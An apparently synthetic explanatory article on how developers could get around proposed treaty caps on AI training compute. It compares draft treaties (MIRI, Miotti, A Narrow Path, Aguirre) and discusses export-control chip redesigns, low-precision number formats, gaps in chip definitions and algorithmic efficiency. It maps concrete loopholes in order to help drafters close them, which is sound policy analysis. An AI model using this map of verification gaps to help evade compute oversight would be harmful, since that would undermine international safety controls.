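# Ways around treaty limits on AI training compute, and how draft treaties answer them

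## Training compute and the draft treaties that would cap it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to fit an artificial intelligence (AI) model to data, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Since 2023, several groups of researchers and campaigners have published draft treaties and plans under which states would ban training any model with more than a fixed number of FLOP. Most of these groups want to postpone artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. No such treaty is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technology that compute rules would need, describes the international proposals as conceptual or at an early stage. According to the survey, they depend on devices such as compute meters inside chips, which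 engineers have not yet built to the standard a treaty would require.

A cap on training compute leaves developers free to change other things. They can use different chips or number formats, improve their algorithms, split the work among several runs or sites, train on a stronger model's answers, or use more compute after training. Whether a cap could hold back capability depends on how much each of these helps and whether the draft treaty's wording covers it.

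### How a training run uses compute

A language model consists mostly of parameters: billions of adjustable numbers that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, a computer runs the model over a huge body of text, compares each prediction with the token that really follows, and nudges the parameters in the direction that would have made the error smaller. For each token, each parameter costs about two operations while the model predicts (one multiplication, one addition) and about four more while the computer works out the correction. Hence the standard estimate:

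training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^13), or about 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP. A model with 16 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs the same total, so a developer limited to a fixed number of FLOP has to choose between a larger model and more text. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for these the formula includes only the parameters in use.

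Pre-training is the first large run, in which a model picks up general patterns from its data. In post-training, developers then fine-tune the model on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the computer strengthens whatever led to success. Both stages change the model's parameters. Inference, the running of a finished model to get answers, does not change them and takes only the two operations per parameter per token that prediction requires. A thousand-token answer from the 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP, so training the model took as much compute as sixty billion such answers. But a firm with enough customers, or one that lets its model work for a very long time on each problem, can use a great deal of compute on inference too.

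### Why drafters count operations

The drafts count operations as a proxy for a model's capabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California that wrote the most detailed draft, gives the clearest account of why. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI's Technical Governance Team writes that it would ideally limit capabilities directly. But a developer finds out what a model can do only once the model exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Estimating compute requires two numbers that the developer chooses before training starts. An inspector can therefore refuse a run before it begins, and a developer is unlikely to exceed the limit by accident.

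Better forecasting would weaken this argument, and the field already has a forecasting tool in scaling laws. These curves, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues documented in 2020, relate pre-training compute to a model's prediction error on text it has not seen. Firms fit the curve to small experiments and extend it to estimate a large model's error. But as MIRI points out, whether a model can help design a pathogen or carry out AI research can't be inferred from its prediction error. Someone must first relate the error to a test score, then show that the score reflects ability outside the test. The curve also assumes fixed algorithms and data quality, and both are improving quickly.

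Capping compute also has practical advantages. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, usually known as the MIRI draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) stress that frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which states can find and watch. They also cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Two governments have less to argue about under a numerical limit than under a rule that depends on whether a weapon or a model is "dangerous", which they can dispute for years.

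MIRI acknowledges that training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Better data and algorithms can make a model more capable than one trained with more compute. Researchers understand how compute affects capability much less well in post-training and inference than in pre-training, and they have not settled how to count FLOP in some difficult cases. MIRI still judges that compute tracks capability reasonably well, especially if states also restrict research on better algorithms. The quality of the measure therefore depends on a second, more contentious rule.

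For these reasons, the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a compute threshold only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some means of updating it. The United States and the European Union have used thresholds this way, to trigger reports and evaluations. Errors in the threshold matter more under a cap. A developer whose harmless model is caught by a filter only has to fill in some forms, while a cap would stop anyone from building the model. Other laws may still cover a dangerous model that a filter misses, but a regime that relies on a cap would permit the kind of model it exists to prevent. The treaty drafters know this, and most of their drafts allow the threshold to be changed.

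### Circumvention and breach

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP. A firm that secretly carries out a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP breaches the cap. Another firm uses only 9 × 10^23 FLOP, but its methods are so much better that its model matches what 2 × 10^24 FLOP could produce when the states signed. The second firm circumvents the cap, because it complies with the wording but still obtains the capability the cap was meant to deny it.

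The two call for different remedies. States need to be able to detect breaches. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, sorts the enforcement measures of eight proposals into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from forbidden work, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. A state could do all three perfectly and still have no case against the second firm. Stopping that firm requires a change to the rule, and Koopmanschap and Barten write that algorithmic progress will force states to lower the threshold over time.

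Drafters can also explicitly prohibit ways of getting around a rule, so that using them breaches the treaty. Article V of the MIRI draft requires states to bring larger groups of AI chips into declared facilities and forbids them to break up a group so that it no longer counts as large. A state that scatters its chips to avoid the rule therefore violates the treaty rather than exploiting a gap in it. This matters because, under Article II, parties assume that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Article XII lets states respond to credible evidence of such an attempt with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military action. The presumption does not apply to a developer who has kept within the limits.

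### The drafts

The first full treaty text, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), dates from November 2023. Miotti wrote it at the AI company Conjecture with Akash Wasil. States would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and would regulate developers and users of systems above a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4, already on sale at the time, was the first model above 10^25 FLOP according to MIRI's *Summary* of its own draft, so on a plain reading Miotti's treaty would have outlawed it. Parties would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the thresholds, which the text calls imperfect proxies, and would negotiate to create an agency that could later adjust them. A separate clause bans human-level AI regardless of its compute. Miotti offered the text as a template,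 and Wasil, in a forum post with the same title, invited others to describe the compute limits in more detail.

Miotti and colleagues published *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan, in 2024 and revised it in April 2025. By then Miotti was running the campaign organisation ControlAI. According to the appendix to Koopmanschap and Barten's study, the plan sets its prohibition at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the 2023 treaty's threshold, and would require licences from 10^25 FLOP upwards. It would also limit the speed of computing clusters. The plan sets no compute threshold for post-training, but developers would need a licence for any modification that raises a model's capability.

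Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, published the first version of his essay in 2023. The March 2025 revision, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), calls for hard caps on the compute used to train and run AI, so that no system becomes too powerful or works too fast. Aguirre wants legal rules and security features in chips to enforce the caps together, and strict liability for developers of the most dangerous systems. His definition of training compute, given on the essay's website, is unusually broad. It includes data preparation and fine-tuning. If another AI model produced the data, it also includes the compute behind that model's output, back to the point where a human made a significant change to the input. The MIRI draft uses a narrower definition, in which a training run is a process that optimises a model's parameters, so using a model to write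 training text would not count.

In June 2025 Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues published *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button*. Koopmanschap and Barten list a single threshold for it, a prohibition above 10^25 FLOP. The proposal focuses on enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes it as combining FLOP caps with chip registries and offline licensing, under which a chip needs a valid licence to keep working.

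MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its draft on 18 November 2025, and Scher and colleagues published a version in conference proceedings in July 2026. The draft has fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and sets three thresholds. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) and post-training above 10^23 FLOP (the Strict Post-training Threshold). Runs below 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) need no permission. Between the Monitored Threshold and the two limits, a developer may train only under supervision. The state must report the run in advance, with all the code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing, and the code may use only techniques from an approved list.

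Scher and colleagues use "post-training" more broadly than usual. They apply it to any training of a model that existed before the agreement, so a firm could not take a model from 2025 and train it with another 9 × 10^23 FLOP. In their commentary, they justify the limit by pointing to these older models, whose parameters are often public and cannot be recalled. The definition also covers the fine-tuning of new models, so it is somewhat unclear how far the clause should reach.

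An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's staff of inspectors and experts, proposes changes to the thresholds and may authorise exceptions, even above the Strict Threshold, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. If delay would create a security risk, its Director-General can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, which requires both governments to agree. This provision matters most for circumvention, because it lets the technical body respond within days when someone finds a way to train a capable model with less compute. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister text that MIRI published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a fifteen-seat council that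 can confirm such a change by majority. No single power could then block a lower threshold, though an outvoted power might leave.

Some proposals use a compute threshold to trigger oversight without capping compute. *New AI safety treaty paper out* announces one that would require rigorous oversight of development above the threshold, including audits of models and information security. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, November 2026) later argued for externally verifiable and auditable constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI.

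The table lists the limits. The rows for *A Narrow Path*, Aguirre and Al Ramiah come from the appendix of Koopmanschap and Barten; the other two come from the treaty texts. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Draft | Total compute: prohibited above | Total compute: regulated above | Post-training | Cluster speed: prohibited above | Cluster speed: regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
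| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | – | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 version | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | licence for changes that raise capability | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre, 2025 version | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | – | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – | – |
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues), 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | prohibited above 10^23 FLOP | – | 16 H100-equivalents, about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s |

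The thresholds above which the drafts prohibit training differ by a factor of a thousand in total compute. The drafters also count FLOP differently. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while the MIRI draft uses 16-bit numbers as its base.

### What a limit on speed adds

A compute cap limits the total operations (FLOP) used to train one model, while a rate cap limits how many operations a cluster of chips can perform per second (FLOP/s). Dividing the first cap by the second gives the shortest time in which a single lawful cluster could reach the forbidden total. At Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes at least 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. At the 10^19 FLOP/s of *A Narrow Path*, it takes at least 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years. Each plan's minimum time is the same at its lower tier, where training requires a licence.

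Three years offers much more protection than 116 days because it gives inspectors and intelligence services a long time to notice that something is wrong. A determined developer could easily wait 116 days. Both periods would be longer in practice, because no cluster runs at its rated speed without pause.

A rate cap is also easier to check than a cap on total compute, because an inspector only has to count the chips and look up their speed, rather than obtain a trustworthy history of what they have done. The usual yardstick is the H100, an Nvidia AI chip, which Scher and colleagues rate at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit numbers. At that speed, 10^20 FLOP/s is about 100,000 H100s and 10^19 FLOP/s about 10,000. A rate cap slows inference as well as training, which is what Aguirre wants from a cap on operation. But a rate cap alone does not limit total compute, since a cluster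 at 10^19 FLOP/s passes 3 × 10^27 FLOP if it runs for ten years. It also does not address several clusters sharing one job.

The MIRI draft has no rate cap in this sense. States may keep clusters of any size if they declare them and let inspectors monitor them, but the draft limits the size of unmonitored clusters. Any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, is a covered chip cluster and must sit in a declared facility. MIRI calculates that a developer using 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach the Strict Threshold. A training run that long would be unprecedented, and somebody might notice it. The calculation assumes that the chips work at full rated speed throughout; at half speed, the run would take four years.

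The cluster limit gives less protection at the lower training thresholds. On the same assumption, 16 chips would pass the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week and the Strict Post-training Threshold of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. Doing either without approval would breach the treaty, but the cluster limit would hardly slow the work. MIRI also concedes that inspectors probably cannot reliably find clusters as small as 16 H100s.

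### The caps and existing models

Published estimates of training compute are incomplete because many developers do not disclose the figure. For the second half of 2025, Scher and colleagues give about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, both from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, whose parameters OpenAI released to the public. The MIRI draft would prohibit new training runs of these sizes, while Al Ramiah's limit would allow them. Scher and colleagues also estimate that, in mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. According to MIRI, about 30 had used more than 10^25.

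The prohibitions at 10^27 FLOP are a hundred times higher than that last threshold, but the compute of frontier training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, according to a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Scher and colleagues cite. If that pace has held since GPT-4 passed 10^25 FLOP in early 2023, the largest runs reached 10^27 during 2026. This is an extrapolation, not a measurement of any particular model, but it suggests that *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would cap training runs at roughly the size of today's largest, while the MIRI draft would limit new models to about a thousandth of that compute.

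MIRI deliberately set its limit low. A training run at the Strict Threshold costs around a million dollars, and MIRI accepts that too low a limit would forgo a great deal of benefit. But nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and MIRI expected better methods to make each FLOP more productive in the year or two before any agreement took effect. It calls the limit a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to build superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins, and any way of getting more out of the same compute makes that gamble riskier.

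The MIRI draft would allow existing models to stay in use, including those far above its limits. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the same thresholds, defends this by arguing that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous. That defence would no longer hold once a developer had trained a model that could do catastrophic harm through inference alone. States would then have to find and monitor even the small clusters capable of running it, which the paper considers perhaps prohibitively difficult.

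## From 2022: chips designed to fit a limit, and number formats

No treaty yet caps training compute, but a chipmaker has already designed around a limit on chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of powerful AI chips to China, and by November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip that fell just outside the restriction. The government took about a year to change the rule.

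### The A800 and the H800

The original rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence for a chip that met two conditions. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, had to be at least 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers meets the second condition, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The Bureau would refuse most licences for China.

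Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 is 4,992. For China, Nvidia made the A800, which kept the A100's arithmetic speed but slowed its links from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it did the same to the H100, which has more than three times the arithmetic threshold, and sold the result as the H800. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this way around the rule was legal.

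Slow links matter because a large model runs on many chips at once, and each has to wait for results from the others. But engineers can shorten the wait by rearranging the work, so by slowing the links Nvidia had given up the property its customers could most easily do without. The Bureau came to believe that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted by CSET. DeepSeek later bore this out when it reported training DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, in a run about three times the size of the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold.

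In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition on links, kept the figure of 4,800, and named the product of speed and bit length total processing performance (TPP). According to SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars*, these changes blocked the A800 and H800 along with several chips from Intel and AMD.

A buyer could still have replaced one large chip with several small ones. The Bureau therefore added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) notes that the limit, 5.92, is just under the A100's 6.04. Half an A100 would have a TPP of about 2,500 but the same density, so it would still need a licence. To get below the limit, a designer has to spread the same performance over more silicon, which costs money.

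The Bureau also created a lower tier. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, it covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Export Compliance Daily reports that the Bureau did this because some chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". Nvidia then designed the H20, which falls outside both parts of this tier. The table gives Nvidia's figures for speed and densities calculated from them.

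| Chip | Links, gigabytes per second | TPP | Density | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.04 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.04 | no | yes |
| H100 | 900 | 15,824 | 19.4 | yes | yes |
| H800 | 400 | 15,824 | 19.4 | no | yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | no | no |

The rule has kept changing since. In February 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the chip entry in the control list, a month after an amendment. In April the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, and that summer it let sales resume. In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened its policy and began to consider licences case by case for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, provided their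 memory bandwidth is also below a limit. Nvidia's H200, whose TPP is more than three times the 2022 threshold of 4,800, falls within that range without any redesign.

### What carries over to a treaty

The 2022 rule covered only chips that met two conditions, and Nvidia escaped it by designing chips that met just one. Drafters can avoid this by making either condition sufficient. The MIRI draft, for example, requires monitoring of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing capacity or memory. It also adds up the capacity of all the chips in a cluster, so replacing large chips with small ones doesn't evade the threshold and the draft doesn't need a density test.

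The MIRI draft's procedure for correcting its definitions looks weaker. In 2023 the Bureau changed what it measured and kept the number the same. The change took about a year and did not need China's agreement. Under Article III of the draft, the Director-General's emergency power covers the training thresholds, the size of clusters and the boundaries of restricted research, but not technical definitions. Changes to definitions have to go through the ordinary procedure, in which either government on the Council has a veto. The technical body could therefore lower a threshold quickly, but if the draft turned out to measure the wrong thing, both governments would have to accept the correction.

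The comparison with a treaty is imperfect because the buyers of the A800 had not agreed to any limits. The American government also had no inspectors in their data centres, so it could stop a chip only at the point of sale. Under the MIRI draft, a large cluster of A800s would sit in a declared facility under the same monitoring as a cluster of A100s, and a training run of 10^24 FLOP would count the same on either. The case is therefore much stronger evidence about limits on chips and clusters than about a cap on training compute. It also does not show whether a government that had signed a treaty would let its own firms design chips that fall just within the treaty's limits.

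### Number formats

The bit length in the American formula matters for a compute cap too. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. An FP32 floating-point number takes 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the scale and 23 for the digits. FP16, FP8 and FP4 split 16, 8 and 4 bits among the same three parts. Four bits allow only sixteen patterns, so a computer using FP4 has to round every value to one of at most sixteen. To keep the rounding error tolerable, engineers give each small block of numbers its own scale factor. Integer formats such as INT8 space their values evenly, whereas floating-point formats place them closer together near zero.

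Shorter numbers take less memory and need smaller circuits, so a chip performs roughly twice as many operations per second each time the length halves. Rounding does limited damage because training makes many small corrections whose errors partly cancel. DeepSeek performed most of the arithmetic for V3 in FP8 and kept the sensitive steps in longer formats. In 2025 Nvidia researchers reported training a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in FP4, with results close to those of an FP8 run. By the standard formula, training the FP4 model took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, not far below the Strict Threshold.

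So the work an operation takes from the hardware varies with the number format. A run of 10^24 operations needs about a quarter as much chip time in FP4 as in FP16, yet the model learns nearly as much if the rounding does little harm. Because what a model learns depends mainly on the number of operations, a cap meant to limit capability should count every operation equally, whatever its bit length. A limit on clusters measures hardware, and the hardware a run occupies depends on operations times bits, so such a limit can sensibly weight speed by bit length, as the American rule does.

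### What the legal definitions count

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so switching to integers did not lower a developer's count. The order did not weight operations by bit length.

The EU AI Act is narrower. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which it defines as operations or assignments involving floating-point numbers. Read literally, this definition excludes arithmetic on integers alone. A developer could hardly train a whole model that way, since integer methods usually keep their scale factors and corrections in floating point, but could do most of the multiplications in integers so that they don't count. This matters little in European law. As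 the lawyer Zach Harned observes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the Act also lets regulators classify a model by indicators and benchmarks, and the Commission can amend the threshold. The same definition would matter more in a treaty whose only test was a compute threshold.

Article II(4) of the MIRI draft counts total operations either in the format the developer used or as their FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher. The table applies this rule to a run of 10^24 operations, converting between formats in proportion to bit length.

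| Format | Operations performed | FP16 equivalent | FLOP under Article II(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| FP16 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| FP8 or INT8 | 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
| FP4 | 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 10^24 |

Operations on short numbers count in full, which is right for a cap on capability. Operations on long numbers count extra, so a developer can't pack several short multiplications into one long one and count it once. The definition seems to cover integer operations too, because it refers to "mathematical operations" in the format used, although the term it defines is "floating-point operations". An annex should explicitly include integers and set the conversion rate, which the draft leaves open. A set rate matters even more for Miotti's 2023 treaty, because its base is the 32-bit number and hardly anyone now trains a large model entirely in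 FP32.

The 2022 text from the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security covers unusual hardware more carefully than the MIRI draft. It lists integer, fixed-point and bitwise operations alongside floating-point ones. It also includes a method for rating analog units, which represent numbers as signal levels and have no bit length. An output that depends on N inputs counts as 2N − 1 operations, and the speed is then multiplied by 8. The MIRI draft has no counterpart to this.

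The 2022 text also requires using the highest score for chips that score differently in different formats. The MIRI draft borrows the American formula to define an H100-equivalent and, like the American rule, excludes the faster speeds that makers advertise for data full of zeros. But it leaves out the instruction to use the highest score. A chip that performs 500 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 8,000 trillion in FP4 would have a TPP of 8,000 by the first figure and 32,000 by the second, making it either half an H100-equivalent or two. Under the current wording, a designer could build a chip for FP4 and declare its FP16 score, which one added sentence requiring the highest score would prevent.

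Rate caps have the same weakness. If inspectors rate a cluster by its speed in FP16, the minimum of 116 days under Aguirre's two caps falls to 58 for a developer who trains in FP8, and to 29 for one who trains in FP4.

### The cluster limit in shorter numbers

The MIRI draft allows up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, a TPP of 253,184. Since TPP is speed times bit length, the time a run takes on such a cluster is:

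time = operations × bit length ÷ (TPP × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that hardware achieves in practice. Scher and colleagues assume FP8 and 50 per cent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Half of 253,184 trillion is about 1.27 × 10^17, and dividing by 8 bits gives 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate, 10^24 operations take 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years, hence their figure of 730 days. FP16 at full speed would give the same result. The other entries in the table follow from the same formula.

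| Format | 10^22 operations (Monitored Threshold) | 10^23 operations (Strict Post-training Threshold) | 10^24 operations (Strict Threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| FP8 | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| FP4 | 4 days | 37 days | 1 year |

The H100 has no circuits for FP4, so the last row requires newer chips, and fewer of those fit under the limit. A run beyond 10^24 operations breaches the treaty whatever the format. But the limit on unmonitored clusters is meant to make such a breach impractically slow, and FP4 halves the delay the drafters counted on. They mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible lower limit, which would restore the two years. The Director-General could make that change at once because it only changes a number.

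In declared facilities, Article VII(4)(c) of the draft also lets the technical body restrict the numerical precision at which chips operate, to tell AI work from other work. Weather models and other scientific programs usually need high-precision numbers, so a facility that runs only such programs loses little if its chips can't compute quickly at low precision. Limits of this kind can't be enforced on a cluster that its owner is free to run unmonitored. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and only two include such limits on speed or precision, both with Scher as lead author.

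### Which chips count

The MIRI draft defines advanced computer chips as those made with a manufacturing process at least as advanced as 28 nanometres, which dates from about 2011. AI chips are a subset of these, made up of specialised chips designed primarily for AI and possibly other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for it. A bracketed note leaves the precise definition to an annex that nobody has written.

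Read literally, the definition excludes any chip made on an older process, however fast it is. This matters little for ordinary digital chips. Older transistors are larger and use more power, so a cluster that matched even a few dozen H100s would be bulky and use a lot of electricity. The exclusion matters more for new kinds of hardware. Photonic processors, which calculate with light, do not depend on the smallest transistors, and manufacturers often build them on processes older than 28 nanometres. The 2022 export rule defined the chips it covered by performance rather than by manufacturing process, and it explicitly named photonic, analog and "spiking" (brain-inspired) units.

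The draft's definition of a cluster may close part of this gap. It covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, and a "networked cluster" need not consist of AI chips. Scher and colleagues read the definition broadly in their commentary. They concede that no clear line separates AI chips from others, and want monitoring for any chips that an owner could configure to train or run AI, if the combined capacity is large enough. But Article VI, under which inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, applies only to AI chips. Other advanced chips move freely among the parties, so whether inspectors follow a new chip depends on the missing annex.

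The formula for capacity also misses some computation, because it counts only multiplications followed by additions, the main operation of today's AI chips. Harned describes a language model of about 3 billion parameters that uses no matrix multiplication and needed up to ten times less memory in training. Nobody has shown that the method works at larger scale, but if it does, a firm could build chips for it that rate at almost zero H100-equivalents. The additions would still count towards the FLOP of a training run, but an inspector who looked only at capacity would see no cluster to monitor.

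Gaming graphics cards are a nearer concern. The 2023 export rule exempts chips with a TPP under 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, as Mondaq notes, so the exemption depends partly on marketing. The MIRI draft's threshold is based on capacity instead. About 53 cards just under the export rule's line exceed 16 H100-equivalents, and they would need monitoring if their owner kept them in one place or linked them for a job. They could be hard to find, because Scher and colleagues expect parties to make reasonable efforts to watch sales above one H100-equivalent, and purchases of two or three cards would go unrecorded. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis, so their conclusion that states could keep newly made chips under control applies only to specialised AI chips.

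A drafter could also put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. In January 2025 the Commerce Department told chip factories to presume that any logic chip from an advanced process was a restricted AI chip unless evidence showed otherwise. Under such a presumption, a vague definition does less harm because doubtful chips are restricted by default.

The thresholds also differ between versions of the text. *Article II*, on the website for the book If Anyone Builds It, rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second, a trivial change from 989 in the proceedings version. It also omits the memory test, which matters more. A firm could respond as Nvidia did in 2022 and design chips to fit the limit, in this case with a lot of memory and deliberately modest arithmetic speed.

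### Restrictions on chip research

Even a perfect definition would become outdated as chips improved. Article VIII therefore restricts research that advances the manufacture of AI-relevant chips or their components (paragraph 1(c)) and research into the design of higher-performance or more efficient AI chips (paragraph 1(d)). The technical body decides whether an activity is prohibited or only controlled. States monitor controlled activities and submit the results for review.

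Both restrictions protect verification. The compute cap would still be meaningful without them, because 10^24 operations on a faster chip are still 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues note that more efficient chips do the same work with less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide. They also want to stop anyone from finding new ways to make chips outside the few plants that inspectors can watch. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert plant for frontier chips is infeasible today, but they expect that to change if the compute needed for a violation falls far enough for simpler chips to suffice. Even then, they argue, the plant would be easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

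A chip with faster FP4 arithmetic clearly falls under 1(d), but a chip like the A800 does not, because it performs no better and is no more efficient than its predecessor, and is new only in that it fits the rule. To stop such a chip, the technical body would have to rely on the opening words of Article VIII, which extend to research that would "undermine verification of compliance". The United States and China could easily disagree about whether a slower chip undermines verification.

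The restriction on manufacturing research would also hold back phone chips, because factories make them with some of the same processes as AI chips. It would be hard to police, too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff and the relevant hardware companies around a million people. Interviews might work for the AI staff. States could monitor the hardware workers individually too if they accept the extra cost, but Scher and colleagues suggest that monitoring the chip manufacturers instead might be cheaper.

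## From 2023: algorithmic efficiency, and proposals to restrict research on it

Better training methods and better data let a model learn the same things from fewer FLOP, even on the same chips. A cap that stays at 10^24 FLOP therefore allows a stronger model every year, and developers can benefit without hiding anything. Four months after Miotti's treaty text of November 2023, researchers published a measurement of how fast language models had been gaining in this way, and later drafts had to address these gains.

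### How researchers measure efficiency

A method that gets the same result with half the compute is twice as efficient. A researcher can compare two methods by training a model with each and measuring the compute needed to reach the same result. Making this comparison across a decade of research is much harder, because hardly anyone trains old designs at a modern scale.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, worked from published results instead. They collected more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023. For about 231 of them they knew the publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and how well the model predicted a standard body of text (Wikipedia articles or an older collection called Penn Treebank). They then fitted a scaling law to these models:

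prediction error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, and the fit determines the other values. To model progress, Ho and colleagues let each parameter and each token count for more each year, at a steady exponential rate. Suppose a parameter counts for twice as much every 17 months, and so does a token. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so an operation counts for twice as much every eight and a half months. They tried about 90 variants of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted the performance of models left out of the fit.

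In the variant Ho and colleagues preferred, the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is an efficiency gain of 2.8× a year, which most writers round to 3×, with an interval of 1.8× to 5.3×. A single advance can equal years of progress at this rate. They estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, though their range runs from 3 to 46. A better balance between model size and amount of training text, which researchers worked out in 2022, cut it by another factor of 2 to 4.

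The study leaves out everything that happens after pre-training, and a model's prediction error is a poor guide to what it can do. Other estimates are still close to the study's. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two: about 4× a year from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and about 3× a year from a study of the falling prices of open models. But Amodei offered his figure as a guess, and the other is based on prices rather than training runs, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

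### Estimates from 3× to 60× a year

In December 2025 Epoch AI, where several of the 2024 study's authors worked, put the rate at about 6× a year, with a range from 1× (no progress) to 50×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes such wide ranges to limited data and "dubious statistical assumptions", and says that relaxing some of these assumptions could change an estimate nearly tenfold. One problem is that developers choose how much compute to use. If those with the best algorithms also use the most compute, a statistical fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. The fit overestimates progress if developers with poor algorithms compensate by using more compute.

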